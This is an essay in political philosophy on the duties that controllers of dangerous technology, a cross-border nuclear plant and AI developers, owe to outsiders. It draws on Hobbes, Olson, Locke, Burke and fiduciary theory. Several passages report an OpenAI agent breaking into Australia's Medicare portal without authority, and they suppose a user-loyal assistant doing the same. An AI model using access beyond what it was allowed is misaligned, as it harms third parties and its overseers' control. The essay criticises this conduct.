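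This answer is reasonable where the law applies. It does not help the villagers near the border plant, because their own sovereign has no authority over the operator. It would also have done little in Australia in July 2026, when nobody knew about the intrusion. In such cases the company has power but no effective superior, and whether it takes care depends on the kinds of support Hobbes relied on for sovereigns.

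The villagers have not authorised the operator to do anything. According to Hobbes, even conquered people become subjects only by submitting in return for their lives, and a captive in chains has agreed to nothing and may escape by any means he can. Living downwind of a reactor falls far short of submitting to a conqueror. If the reactor poisons the villagers, the operator therefore cannot use the sovereign's defence that the people harmed had authorised its actions.

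But taking away this defence does not give the villagers a claim. Hobbes held that every obligation arises from some act of the person who has it, and the operator has promised the villagers nothing. Outsiders can fare much worse than subjects in his system. He wrote in chapter 28 that any harm to a declared enemy is lawful, even if the enemy was never subject to the law. According to a course page on Hobbes at Pomona College, the sovereign may punish only in response to a crime, but may treat "even innocent enemies" with hostility. Hobbes wrote in chapter 30 that colonists may not exterminate the people they find in a new country, but may force them to live closer together. The villagers are not enemies of the plant, but any claim they have to safety needs a different basis, such as the ordinary duty not to injure others through carelessness.

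### Conscience and the fear of God

The law of nature applies to company directors as it does to everyone else, and some directors may fear God's judgement. But Hobbes recognised that this fear does not restrain everyone. In chapter 31 he wrote that atheists, and people who think God takes no interest in human conduct, remain in God's power but are not his subjects, because they neither hope for his rewards nor fear his threats.

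A board of directors may include people of several faiths and of none, and the villagers cannot know what any of them believes. A dozen people may also share in a decision to postpone a repair without it troubling anyone's conscience. Conscience can still protect people, as when an engineer refuses to sign a safety certificate. It also influenced kings, but Hobbes thought they needed other reasons to protect their subjects as well.

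### The stationary bandit

The American economist Mancur Olson gave a more exact version of the argument from self-interest in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993). A roving bandit takes everything he can carry, because he will not be back. If he settles down and keeps other thieves out, he does better by taking a regular share, since people produce more when they can keep some of what they produce. He will also pay for roads and policing if they raise output enough. Olson mentioned a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who taxed people heavily, but whom they much preferred to the roving bandits his army had defeated.

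The argument also shows how much a selfish ruler will provide. Suppose he takes a share *t* of the country's output *Y*, and spending *G* on public works raises that output. He wants to make *tY*(*G*) − *G* as large as possible, so he stops spending when

*t* × *Y*′(*G*) = 1,

where *Y*′(*G*) is the extra output from one more pound of spending. If he takes half of everything, he stops when the last pound adds two pounds to output. The country as a whole would gain if he went on until the last pound added only one. So he protects people to some extent, but less than would be good for them. Olson added that a ruler who does not expect to last has reason to seize whatever he can, like the roving bandit.

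The same calculation applies to safety. Suppose a controller cares only about its own costs and would bear a share *s* of any harm its technology causes. It will spend on safety until the last pound prevents 1/*s* pounds of expected harm, or spend nothing if *s* is zero. A controller that would bear a tenth of the harm will stop when the last pound prevents ten pounds of expected harm, so it will forgo a precaution that prevents only nine pounds of harm for each pound spent.

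The share differs from one technology to another. A meltdown destroys the operator's reactor, so the operator has a strong reason to prevent one, but it has less reason to worry about a slow leak that drifts over the border. An AI agent that breaks into a stranger's server may do its developer no harm if nobody notices. The people who make the decisions can also bear a smaller share than their company does. A manager may have retired by the time the waste casks leak, and shareholders can lose no more than they invested. In this way a company is closer to Hobbes's assembly than to his king, because the people in charge can do well while the company does badly.

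Hobbes argued that when a king dies and leaves an infant heir, the guardian should be someone with a strong interest in preserving the child's authority and little to gain from the child's death. Putting the infant in the power of people who would gain from harming him "is not tuition [guardianship], but treachery". A company that saves money by exposing strangers to danger would fail that test.

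### If rulers need people less

Hobbes and Olson both assumed that a ruler needs the people he rules. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann and colleagues, argues that this could stop being true even of governments. States and economies have served people fairly well partly because they needed human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI systems come to do most of this work more cheaply, a government could raise its money from the profits of AI companies and would have less reason to care whether its citizens were healthy, educated or content. This could happen without anyone seizing power, since each firm or ministry could have a sensible reason to replace its staff.

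In Olson's model, the bandit would gain little by protecting the people he taxes, because output would no longer depend much on them. They would also find it harder to resist, because an automated police force has fewer officers who might refuse to fire on a crowd. A king who owned enough machines could be rich even if his subjects were poor, which Hobbes wrote was impossible.

This argument is about what might happen, and the evidence for it is indirect. The closest parallel is probably states that live on oil revenue, many of which give little weight to what their citizens want. Norway has had large oil revenues for decades and remains a democracy. It had strong institutions before it found oil, which suggests that such institutions can survive when a state depends less on its people's taxes. But Norway has always needed its people's work, so it is only a partial test.

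The point applies more immediately to companies, because they have never needed most of the people they endanger. The border plant, for example, would sell just as much electricity if nobody lived in the village.

### Disobedience and revolt

A king whose subjects stop obeying him soon loses his army and his tax revenue. The villagers cannot put that pressure on the reactor's operator, because they owe it no obedience and the reactor runs whether or not they cooperate. Similarly, an Australian with Medicare who paid for ChatGPT could have cancelled her subscription, but the agent would still have entered the portal.

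Employees are in a different position, and some of what Hobbes wrote about soldiers applies to them. He thought that a subject could often refuse a dangerous or dishonourable task, unless the refusal would defeat the purpose for which the state exists. A company's engineers can likewise refuse to restart a reactor or release a model, and if enough of them refuse, the company has to listen. This protects outsiders when the engineers care about them and are hard to replace. Software that did the engineers' work would make them easy to replace.

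Rebellion is an even weaker protection. People have to know who is endangering them before they can revolt, and the Australian government did not learn of the Medicare intrusion for nearly three months. The villagers know where the danger comes from, but if they marched on the plant they would meet another country's police, and if they damaged it they might cause the accident they feared. Rebellion also follows a period of neglect, so it comes too late if the neglect has already caused a meltdown.

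A passage in chapter 31 shows how much Hobbes relied on rulers being vulnerable. He argued that God has the right to rule because nobody can resist God's power, and that a man with such power would have had no reason not to rule by it. People agreed to set up a sovereign because no one was that strong. If a technology made its controller nearly impossible to resist, the controller would no longer have reason to treat people well out of fear of them. By Hobbes's argument about God, the controller might even have a right to rule. Most people would reject the argument rather than accept that conclusion.

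### The people a company does need

A defender of companies could object that this ignores the people companies depend on. Customers can leave quickly, and far more easily than subjects can overthrow a king. Staff can resign, investors can sell their shares, and governments can withdraw licences or pass new laws. In these ways a company is weaker than a sovereign and has more to fear from behaving badly. OpenAI's costly review of its agents' past behaviour suggests that other people's opinions matter to it.

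This reply is good but incomplete. A company that fears its customers has a reason to protect the villagers only if the customers find out what is happening to the villagers and care enough to act. The plant's customers might mainly want cheap electricity. Its investors would worry about an accident that led to lawsuits, but not much about one that injured only people with no access to a court. Plant workers who live nearby share the villagers' danger and are probably their best allies inside the company, whereas the staff of an AI developer may be no more exposed to its agents than anyone else. A government may press hard for safety, as Australia's has begun to do, or it may be lenient with a company that supplies a third of the country's electricity.

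Hobbes's king was supposed to need the people he protected. A company may not need the outsiders it puts at risk, so they are safer when the people it does need happen to share their danger or take up their cause.

### Using chapter 30 without the covenant

Most of what supports the sovereign's duty in Hobbes's theory does not apply to companies, but much of the duty itself does. A plant manager can understand what it would mean to take the villagers' safety as seriously as a good sovereign takes its people's, without believing in the covenant or expecting a rebellion.

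She would count harms other than deaths. A leak that killed nobody could still make the villagers' milk unsaleable and drive them from their homes, which would be a loss of safety on Hobbes's definition. She could not watch over each villager, but she could set strict rules for running the reactor, publish the reasons for them and make sure someone answered villagers' complaints. She would want advice from inspectors whose pay did not depend on restarting the reactor on time, and she would hear them separately. She would set money aside for people injured in an accident, so that they did not have to rely on the company's goodwill. She would also allow no more danger on the far side of the border than on the near side, which goes beyond Hobbes, who required equal treatment only among subjects.

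An AI developer could adapt most of this, for instance by setting general rules about what its agents may do on other people's computers and by having a person answer its complaints line.

The duty in chapter 30 to hold on to power and teach people not to question it should not carry over. A company might follow Hobbes's reasoning and conclude that it must keep full control of its technology because less careful rivals would otherwise take over. But Hobbes expected civil war if a sovereign gave up its powers, and nothing comparable follows if the plant's operator lets an outside inspector shut down the reactor. A company that refuses such an inspector in the name of safety would have to show that people are safer without one.

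## Power held in trust for others

In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke agreed with Hobbes that people set up governments to be safe, but he thought it foolish to submit to an unlimited ruler for protection from one's neighbours. He compared people who do this to people who guard against polecats and foxes but think it safe to be eaten by lions. Locke held that a government has its power on trust. A trustee controls something, usually money or land, that he must use for another person's benefit.

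### Locke's trust and its judges

Locke argued that this trust requires a legislature to govern by settled, published laws that are the same for rich and poor and aim at the people's good. It may not tax people without their consent or that of their representatives, and it may not hand over its power to make laws to anyone else. Rulers who act against the trust forfeit their power, which returns to the people.

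Hobbes argued that a sovereign cannot break an agreement with its subjects because it never made one. But a trust can limit power without such an agreement. A bank that agrees to manage an orphan's inheritance has made no bargain with the orphan, but the purpose of the inheritance still limits what the bank may do with it. In the same way, the purpose for which people set up a government limits their ruler, even if he has promised them nothing.

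Locke wrote that "the people shall be judge" of whether a ruler has broken the trust, since anyone who appoints a deputy must be able to decide whether he has done his job and dismiss him if he hasn't. Hobbes would have expected this to end in civil war. Locke replied that people put up with a great deal of bad government before they revolt, and that a ruler who uses force against the purpose of his office is the one who starts the war. He may have been right about how patient people are, but a remedy that they use only after years of abuse is too slow to make a reactor's operator repair its cooling system.

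In Locke's theory, the people both grant a ruler's power and benefit from it, so it seems natural that they should judge how the ruler uses it. The villagers across the border from the plant granted no such power. Locke thought that travelling on a country's roads counted as tacit consent to its government, but the villagers may never have crossed the border. He also expected a government to deal with foreigners to the advantage of its own people.

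### Burke and the East India Company

By 1783 the East India Company, a London trading firm with private shareholders, was collecting taxes, keeping an army and running courts across much of India. The people it ruled had no say in who governed them. Edmund Burke, a member of parliament, estimated that there were at least thirty million of them, more than four times the population of Great Britain.

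On 1 December 1783 Edmund Burke spoke in the House of Commons for a bill that would have put the East India Company under commissioners chosen by Parliament. The bill's opponents said it violated the Company's charter and that chartered rights were sacred. Burke answered that Magna Carta was a charter to restrain power, while the Company's charter created power and a monopoly.

He argued that people are naturally equal, so nobody has a natural right to rule others or shut them out of a trade. Such power is artificial, and only the benefit of the people under it can justify it. Whoever holds it therefore holds it in trust, and "it is of the very essence of every trust to be rendered accountable". If the holder uses the power for some other purpose, it should end.

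This argument does not require the people of India to have appointed the Company or consented to it. But Burke said the Company should answer to Parliament, which had given it its trust and which he thought was the only body able to grasp the scale of the abuse and pass an effective law against it. Parliament might have had some excuse for looking on, he said, if it had had nothing to do with the charter. Burke thus separated two roles that Locke had given to the same people, since the Company had to govern for the benefit of Indians but answer for this to the British.

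Burke thought Parliament should take away a company's charter only if the abuse was great, affected something important, was habitual rather than accidental, and could not be cured under the company's existing constitution. He believed that the East India Company met all four conditions, partly because its shareholders could not be relied on to correct it. He said that men who had made fortunes by misconduct in India bought shares so that they could vote to protect themselves.

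The fate of the bill shows the weakness of relying on Parliament. Much of the opposition concerned which London politicians would control the Company's valuable appointments, and the thirty million people whose government was at stake had no part in the dispute. The Commons passed the bill, but the Lords rejected it after George III let it be known that he would regard anyone who voted for it as an enemy.

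Burke's reasoning fits the border plant quite well. The operator can run its reactor only because the state licenses it, so on Burke's view the state must make sure the operator does not abuse that licence, even if the people the reactor endangers live abroad. The reasoning fits OpenAI less well. American law allows the company to exist, but no government gave it authority over anyone in Australia, and much of its power comes from its own staff and computers.

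### A duty that comes with the power

Some modern legal theorists dispense with the person who entrusts the power. They start from the private law of fiduciaries, people such as trustees, guardians and lawyers, who have discretion over someone else's interests and must use it for that person's benefit. Leib and Galoob, in *Fiduciary Political Theory* (2016), quote a list of the usual marks of such a relationship from the Canadian case *Frame v. Smith* (1987):

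- The fiduciary has some discretion or power.
- The fiduciary can use it unilaterally in a way that affects the beneficiary's legal or practical interests.
- The beneficiary is peculiarly vulnerable to the fiduciary, or at the fiduciary's mercy.

Consent is not on the list. Guardians have fiduciary duties to small children, who cannot agree to anything.

Fox-Decent and Criddle (2009), in *The Fiduciary Constitution of Human Rights*, apply the idea of power held in trust to states. They argue that because a state takes on powers that nobody subject to them can resist, without asking each person, it has a fiduciary duty to give everyone under its power, citizen or not, equal security under the rule of law. Human rights, in their view, are the claims people have against the state because of this duty.

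*Keeping the Promise of Public Fiduciary Theory* (Criddle and Fox-Decent, 2016) argues from two principles, that nobody should be a mere instrument of someone else's purposes and that nobody should live under another's arbitrary power. It holds that power over others is domination unless it takes the legal form of a fiduciary relationship. The power-holder must have due regard for the beneficiaries' interests, take their views into account, and be prepared to explain how its actions serve them.

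On this view, a state acts legitimately only if its actions can always be interpreted as taken "on behalf of every agent subject to the state's power". This test does not give each person a veto. A state may build a power station that makes one town slightly less safe, but it needs a justification that treats the townspeople's safety as important in itself. It could not justify the choice of site by pointing out that the town has few voters. Criddle and Fox-Decent compare the test to how courts review limits on human rights. A court first asks whether the state has infringed a right, and then whether the infringement was a proportionate means to a public end. The state must show that it kept the effects as small as it could.

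The three marks cannot be enough by themselves to show that someone holds power in trust, because a kidnapper meets all of them: he has discretion, he acts unilaterally, and his victim is at his mercy. He owes it to her to let her go, and managing her captivity for her benefit would not fulfil that duty. States differ from kidnappers if Kant was right that neighbours must set up a common law. Someone then has to hold the power to enforce that law, and it makes sense to ask that they hold it for everybody.

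It is less clear that anyone must hold the power of a reactor's operator or an AI developer. The villagers could say that they don't want the reactor at all, and so have no need of a trustee for it. If they are right, the operator has a duty to shut it down, and running it with great concern for them would not fulfil that duty. AI developers often answer that if they did not build a dangerous system, someone less careful would. If that were true, their position would be more like the state's, but developers have an interest in believing it.

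### Who the beneficiaries are

Seth Davis (2014), in *The False Promise of Fiduciary Government*, objects that public officials have nothing like a trustee's beneficiaries. In a passage that Leib and Galoob quote, he points out that trust law defines a trustee's duties by reference to "a discrete class of beneficiaries" with discernible interests. A trustee who invests for two orphans knows who they are and, roughly, what would be good for them, but an official serves a large and changing public whose members want different things.

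Leib and Galoob think this is a problem only for theories that rely on a close analogy with private trusts. The political philosopher Rutger Claassen replies more specifically, in *A Fiduciary Theory of Property* (2025), that some fiduciaries serve a purpose instead of particular people. A judge represents neither party to a lawsuit, but she still has to use her authority for the purpose of her office. Other fiduciaries serve many people at once. For example, a member of parliament has to strike a fair compromise among her constituents, and she is usually one of them.

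Davis's objection is also weaker for safety than for government in general, because no one needs to ask the villagers to know that they don't want radioactive milk. The objection is stronger when deciding how much safety to provide and at what cost, because some villagers might accept a slightly higher risk in return for cheap electricity, while others would refuse however cheap it was. Trustees with several beneficiaries already face such conflicts, and the law expects them to be even-handed.

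If the operator serves a purpose, as a judge does, it may owe its duty to that purpose, safe power, and not to any villager in particular. The villagers would then be back in Feinberg's Nowheresville, where people have duties but nobody can complain of being wronged. The judge example suggests that this need not follow, since someone who loses a case because the judge took a bribe has a complaint of her own. But a fiduciary theory of safety would have to say that the purpose includes doing right by each person at risk.

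Davis also looked at what happened when American courts treated officials as fiduciaries. In *United States v. Mandel*, a federal court held that a governor of Maryland could be guilty of fraud for promoting a law that benefited his friends in the racetrack business, even though prosecutors had not shown that anyone had offered him a bribe. Critics said this could turn ordinary political patronage into a federal crime. In *Skilling v. United States*, the Supreme Court confined the offence to bribes and kickbacks because a broad duty of loyalty to the public was too vague to enforce as criminal law.

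A case about the property of Native American tribes points the other way, because there the trust was fairly definite. The federal government manages funds for the tribes and has long accepted duties like those of a private trustee. But when the Jicarilla Apache Nation asked for documents about alleged mismanagement, the Supreme Court allowed the government to withhold legal advice that a private trustee would have had to disclose. Its reason was that the government represents many competing public interests. A company that claimed to be a trustee for everybody could make the same excuse to anyone in particular. (Trusteeship has served as a cover for worse, as in the "legalized plunder" of Native land in Oklahoma that Davis, in *Empire and the Political Economy of Fiduciary Law*, describes.)

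Some scholars think the idea of fiduciary duty has been applied too widely. Balkinization's *Fiduciary Creep* (2020) quotes the legal scholar James Grimmelmann on proposals to treat legislators, jurors "and even friends as fiduciaries". *Against Fiduciary Constitutionalism*, which criticises attempts to read the United States constitution in fiduciary terms, says people should be wary of an argument so convenient and malleable. Their suspicion is reasonable, because if any powerful person can count as a fiduciary, the word adds little to the claim that powerful people should behave well.

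### Whether motives matter

Leib and Galoob accept that fiduciary ideas suit some public offices, especially a judge's, but think these ideas demand more than most public law does. On their account, fiduciary norms govern how a fiduciary deliberates as well as how she behaves. She must serve the beneficiary for the right reasons, keep looking for new information about the beneficiary's interests, and change her plans when necessary.

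Leib and Galoob illustrate this with a doctor who has badly botched every operation of a certain kind she has performed. A patient who doesn't know her record asks for the operation, and the doctor happens to guess correctly which tendon to cut. Even a perfect operation carries a 30 per cent risk of injury, and this patient is injured. The doctor did what a competent surgeon would have done, so on the view Leib and Galoob discuss, she has committed no crime. They say that if fiduciary norms applied to her, she would have broken them by being careless with someone who trusted her, even if the patient had come to no harm.

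International law mostly concerns what states do, so Leib and Galoob conclude that it is a poor fit for fiduciary theory. They argue that a state that refused to deport people only to please an ally would comply with human rights law but fail as a fiduciary, because it acted for the wrong reason.

Criddle and Fox-Decent reply that this is a theory of friendship rather than of fiduciary law. Two of the strictest rules for fiduciaries forbid them to enter transactions in which they have a personal interest without the beneficiary's consent, and to keep unauthorised profits. Neither rule depends on motive. A trustee can break either one in good faith, and a trustee who serves her beneficiary well out of fear of a lawsuit or hope of heaven has done all that the law requires. Following Kant, they add that the law can compel actions but not virtue.

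However, they think that conduct matters as well as results. A careful fiduciary has to define the problem, identify her options, weigh them, and arrive at a reasonable justification for her choice. Conduct also matters in parts of human rights law. A state breaks the Convention against Torture if it deports someone when there are substantial grounds for believing that he is in danger of torture, even if no one tortures him afterwards.

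This version of the theory is more useful to people outside a company. Villagers cannot tell whether the plant manager cares about them, but an inspector can check whether she considered their exposure before postponing a repair. Leib and Galoob are still right that good luck is no defence. Even if the agent that entered the Medicare portal opened no patient records, OpenAI may have taken too little care before letting it act on the internet.

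### Owners as fiduciaries

Claassen extends the theory from governments to people and companies who own things that others depend on. He argues that most theories of property give owners absolute authority within the law. On these theories, however much the state restricts what owners may do, they need not justify their remaining choices to anyone. Claassen thinks owners must sometimes justify those choices, even when no law requires it.

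Claassen's argument starts from gaps in contracts and property law. No contract can foresee everything, so a supplier who has bought special machinery for one customer is at that customer's mercy when the contract runs out. Property law never defines the limits of owners' rights in enough detail to settle every effect they have on outsiders, such as pollution. In both cases an owner can take unfair advantage of people who cannot protect themselves. Claassen argues that where this risk is serious enough, the owner has a fiduciary duty not to exploit them. He uses the term "negative beneficiary" for someone who agreed to nothing and only suffers the effects of another's ownership.

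The villagers closely fit that description, because the operator saves money by going without a second cooling system while they bear part of the risk. Claassen's duty does not depend on belonging to the same community, so it applies even though the villagers live in another country.

Claassen judges whether an advantage is unfair by a theory of justice that entitles everyone to the means of meeting basic needs. Suppose competing owners of desert wells sell water at twenty dollars, and a thirsty traveller cannot pay. Claassen thinks that the owners exploit her even though the price is a fair market price, and that a state that capped the price would be enforcing a duty they already had. The legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein objects that solving problems such as climate change is a job for public authorities, and that owners had no prior obligation to do it. Claassen answers that using child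 labour to make textiles was exploitative before any state prohibited it.

The resulting duty is weaker than a trustee's. A trustee must put the beneficiary's interests before her own, whereas owners in Claassen's account may pursue their own purposes as long as they do not exploit anyone. An operator could make large profits and give the villagers nothing, provided that it did not unfairly endanger their health and homes. This may be the right standard for a business, but it is hard to distinguish from an ordinary duty not to harm people. A critic could say that the duty follows from the theory of justice alone and that calling it "fiduciary" adds nothing.

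Claassen's best answer is that regulators often know too little to write good rules, for the same reasons that private parties cannot write complete contracts. A fiduciary duty leaves decisions to the owner, who knows more, but requires the owner to take other people into account. This argument fits AI developers, since only OpenAI could search the records of its own agents. But the owner's greater knowledge also makes the duty hard to check, because the owner can hide more.

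To make the duty effective, Claassen proposes letting courts enforce it case by case and giving the people affected a share in the owner's decisions. His example of court enforcement is a 2021 Dutch court ruling that Shell had breached its duty of care by not cutting its emissions in line with the Paris Agreement. An appeal court overturned the ruling in 2024, though it accepted that such a breach was possible in principle. As a way of sharing decisions, he mentions voting rights for a company's workers. Similarly, the villagers might elect a member of the plant's board, who could then see the repair schedule before the reactor restarted.

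### Users and everyone else

Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues on different grounds that AI developers have fiduciary duties, without using a general theory of property. The argument concerns people who use an AI assistant over weeks or months for advice, work or companionship. They come to rely on the assistant, but the developer controls how it behaves and what it remembers, and users cannot inspect any of this.

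Lange denies that such control is enough to make the developer a fiduciary. Employers have discretion over matters vital to their employees, but the law does not generally treat them as their employees' fiduciaries. Someone instead becomes a fiduciary by undertaking, expressly or by implication, to act in another person's interest, when that person reasonably relies on that undertaking. Lange argues that developers do this through the design of their products. An assistant that seems attentive and concerned for its user invites her to rely on it, and the developer cannot cancel that invitation with a clause in the terms of service.

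A developer that holds power in trust owes its users four duties. Loyalty forbids it to put its interest in keeping them online before their welfare. Care requires it to look for harms they could not notice themselves, such as a delusion that grows over months of conversation. Candour requires it to tell them about important changes, and good faith limits the purposes for which it may make those changes. A developer can break these duties without harming anyone, just as a trustee does wrong by investing trust money in her own business even if the business does well.

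Lange applies this argument only to people who use an assistant voluntarily. It does not cover the people insured by Medicare, because OpenAI's agent was never presented to them as a helper and they did not rely on it. The same is true of the villagers. On this basis, a developer owes its most demanding duties only to people who chose to deal with it and could stop.

Lange's argument was about users, so this isn't a fault in it. Undertakings explain well why a lawyer owes her client more than she owes a passer-by. But a lawyer's loyalty to her client can be bad for the other side. Similarly, an assistant that served its user's interests with no other limit might break into a government portal if the user wanted the data. Lange allows developers to change a system to protect third parties, provided that this is their real reason, but the protection must come from some other duty.

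There seem to be two ways to give non-users a fiduciary claim. One is to accept Criddle and Fox-Decent's view that power over people can create a fiduciary duty even if the holder of that power never undertook to act for them. The other is to find an undertaking that a developer has made to everyone.

### OpenAI's duty to humanity

OpenAI appears to have committed itself to act on humanity's behalf. In its Charter, published in April 2018, it says that "our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". It also says that it expects to need a great deal of money, and that it will act diligently to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders that could compromise broad benefit.

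That second promise falls short of a trustee's duty. Trustees must avoid conflicts of interest altogether unless the beneficiary agrees to them, and no one can ask humanity whether it agrees. A company with investors and products to sell will always have some conflict between earning money and taking care. OpenAI was therefore promising less than "fiduciary" normally means.

A court would be unlikely to enforce the sentence as a private trust, because English and American law generally require such a trust to have identifiable beneficiaries, and humanity is a very indefinite class. Davis's objection is debatable when applied to governments, but for private trusts it is the law. Charities are an exception because they may serve a purpose instead, and OpenAI began as a non-profit. But the directors of a non-profit owe their duties to the organisation and its purpose, and state attorneys general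 are the main enforcers of those duties.

In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised, leaving its non-profit foundation in control of a public benefit corporation. Directors of such a corporation must balance the shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of the people whom the company materially affects. But under the law of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, directors owe those people no duty on account of their interests, so in Hohfeld's terms the people affected have no claim. As part of the reorganisation OpenAI also agreed that on questions of safety and security its directors would consider only the company's mission, not the shareholders' returns. This commitment comes closer to a trustee's loyalty than anything in the Charter, but it too gives no claim to someone insured by Medicare.

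The Charter might still create a moral duty. On Lange's account, an undertaking does so only if people rely on it, and most of humanity has never heard of this one. Some people may have relied on it, such as employees who joined because of it or officials who thought the company needed less supervision. An undertaking is also a fragile basis for a duty to strangers, since a company could rewrite its charter and tell them that the undertaking no longer applied. The villagers would still have a claim to a safe reactor even if the operator took a pledge off its website.

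The sentence is more convincing if it acknowledges a duty that the company would have anyway, because of what its systems can do to people. On that reading, critics can judge OpenAI by a standard it has accepted. A trustee who discovers that her agent has broken into the beneficiary's house should tell him promptly, which OpenAI failed to do after the Medicare breach.

### Loyalty to shareholders

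In 2016, before today's AI assistants, the American legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed that companies holding large amounts of personal data should be "information fiduciaries", with duties to their users like those of doctors and lawyers. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected three years later that a company which makes its money by watching its users and selling their attention cannot also be loyal to them, especially while its directors have duties to shareholders. In a passage that Claassen quotes, they called the tension "too deep to resolve without fundamental reform".

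Balkin's side can fairly reply that directors may not break the law to enrich shareholders, so any statutory duties to users would come first. Doctors at profitable hospitals manage a similar conflict. But statutory duties would not remove the financial incentive. A doctor can usually separate her advice from the hospital's finances, whereas Lange observes that an AI assistant may be trained to keep users engaged, which makes its advice hard to separate from the developer's finances. Lange concludes that a developer must stop the activity if it can neither remove such a conflict nor keep the conflict from shaping its decisions.

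Third parties would be worse placed than users under such a scheme. Shareholders can vote directors out and users can cancel their subscriptions, but the many third parties can do neither. Directors asked to be loyal to all three groups would probably put third parties last. A narrower duty, such as Claassen's duty not to exploit or a duty not to endanger people carelessly, requires less of directors and is easier to check.

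Khan and Pozen also feared that the label would make companies look more trustworthy than they were and replace stronger measures, such as changes to the business model. To avoid this, Lange offers fiduciary duties as a complement to regulation, and Claassen would accept giving the people affected a share of control if courts proved too weak. The danger is greatest when a company calls itself a trustee, because it is usually asking to keep its power. Burke, by contrast, called the East India Company a trustee to argue that Parliament could take its power away.

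## What states owe to people outside their borders

In Hobbes's theory, subjects have authorised their ruler, and in Locke's, the people can dismiss theirs. Foreigners have not authorised a state's rulers and cannot dismiss them, but the state's choices can still harm them. Villagers living near a plant just across the border, for example, have no say in its licence. People endangered by a foreign AI company are in much the same position, so the duties of states to foreigners are probably the closest political parallel to the duties of controllers to affected third parties.

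The fiduciary theories of government only partly cover this case, because they mainly concern people the state claims authority to govern. The country with the reactor neither taxes nor polices the village. A theory that covers the villagers has to explain why a state owes anything to people it claims no authority over.

### Trustees of humanity

In *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity*, the international lawyer Eyal Benvenisti (2013) compares the states of the past to large estates separated by rivers or deserts, and today's states to small flats in a crowded tower block that two hundred families share and none can leave. He concludes that governments hold their power in trust for humanity as well as for their own citizens.

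Benvenisti, in *AJIL Symposium*, a summary written for an online debate about the article, gives three grounds for this conclusion:

- People value self-determination because it lets them run their own lives. Choosing their own government does not give them this if foreign governments make many of the decisions that affect them.
- All people have equal moral worth, so a government that treats foreigners worse than its citizens must be able to justify the difference.
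- The earth belongs to everyone, so a state that keeps other people off part of it owes them an explanation.

Christopher McCrudden argues in *AJIL Symposium*, a reply from the same debate, that these foundations are weak. He says Benvenisti cites philosophers who believe in equal moral worth but never explains why people have it, so it is hard to tell whether it requires more of states than respecting foreigners' human rights. McCrudden also reads Benvenisti as claiming that humanity once gave states their territory, and sees no historical evidence that this happened.

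Benvenisti's argument may not depend on the history. He mentions a comparison, which Grotius took from Cicero, between the earth and a theatre where people have a right to their seats only while the show lasts. In such a theatre, someone who spreads his coat over three seats owes the people standing an explanation, even if nobody met to allocate the seats. McCrudden's complaint about equal worth is harder to answer, but it matters less for safety, since few people would deny that a foreigner's life counts for something.

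The duties Benvenisti derives are modest. A state must take foreigners' interests into account when it makes and carries out policy, and must give the people affected a voice in its decisions. It must also accommodate their interests when it loses nothing by doing so, and perhaps accept some loss in a catastrophe. These duties bind legislatures, ministers and courts, whether or not other states reciprocate.

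Benvenisti does not require a state to give foreigners' interests the same weight as those of its citizens. He also leaves aside how states should share the work of solving global problems, because he does not want to burden them before there is a fair way to divide it.

For the border plant, these duties would require the government to publish its radiation readings in the villagers' language, which costs almost nothing. They might not require a second cooling system. The government would have to consider installing one and listen to the villagers' case for it, but could then refuse because of the expense, unless the exception for catastrophes covers preventing them as well as helping afterwards.

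Someone also has to decide whether a state can help foreigners without loss to itself. Benvenisti cites the eighteenth-century philosopher Christian Wolff, who thought that a nation with plenty of grain ought to sell some to a nation that is short of it, provided the seller does not risk a shortage. Wolff let the nation with the grain judge that risk. Governments with the same discretion over whether to protect foreigners will often decide that the loss to themselves would be too great.

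McCrudden has the opposite worry, that the duties are not minimal because they apply to every decision that might harm anyone abroad. His example is the British debate about leaving the European Convention on Human Rights, which could encourage governments with worse records to defy the court that enforces it. On Benvenisti's view, Britain would have to consider this when deciding its policy. The duty is narrower for dangerous technology, since a state would only have to consider the people whom the technology could seriously harm.

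### A cover for empire

The idea that rulers hold power in trust for humanity has been used to justify colonial rule. The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel argued in 1758 that the earth belongs to all mankind and that nations must therefore make good use of it. He concluded that Europeans, who were short of space at home, could lawfully settle land that "savages" did not particularly need. In 1885 the powers that met in Berlin to settle their claims in Africa said they were concerned for the well-being of its peoples. After the First World War, the League of Nations called its new form of colonial rule a trust.

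*Introduction* (2015), the editors' preface to a law journal issue on Benvenisti's idea, explains how the argument worked. If sovereigns must use their resources for everyone's benefit, one that fails to do so may lose its territory to another that claims it will do better.

Benvenisti replies that his version only limits what states may do. Under it, states invite foreigners to take part in decisions that affect them, but gain no right to intervene in other states. In *The Paradoxes of Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity*, Benvenisti (2015) adds that "we should not trust our trustees", who have to prove that they are serving other people's interests. He prefers "trustee" to "steward" because the word's history is a warning that trustees may abuse their power.

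This is a good reply to the Berlin powers, who claimed to be acting for Africans without giving them a say, because a duty to listen to Africans would not have given Europeans a right to rule them. It is a weaker reply to Vattel, because Benvenisti also argues that the earth belongs to everyone. Someone who accepts that premise could still say that a state which wastes its land has failed as a trustee, and that other states may step in. Benvenisti avoids this conclusion by deriving only minimal duties, but the premise itself is compatible with it.

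Another difficulty, which McCrudden raises, is that the duties apply equally to all states, so Haiti would have to consider the interests of the United States just as the United States would have to consider Haiti's. The United States has many more lawyers and diplomats, so it could probably use a right to be heard in Haiti much more effectively than Haiti could use one in Washington. In *R2H and the Prospects For Peace*, David Luban (2018), who builds on Benvenisti's work, acknowledges the fear that such duties are a "Trojan horse" for powerful interests, but thinks this fear rests on a misunderstanding of what the duties require.

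The danger is smaller if a state owes foreigners a hearing only about activities that put them at serious risk. Haiti would then owe Americans few hearings, because little that happens in Haiti seriously endangers them. International law has mostly developed in this narrower way, starting with pollution.

### The smelter at Trail

In the 1920s a private company ran a large lead and zinc smelter at Trail in British Columbia, about eleven kilometres north of the American border. Its sulphur dioxide drifted down the Columbia valley and damaged crops and timber in Washington State. The farmers had no vote in Canada, and courts in British Columbia would probably have refused to hear a claim about damage to foreign land. The company could not buy the damaged farms because Washington restricted land ownership by foreigners.

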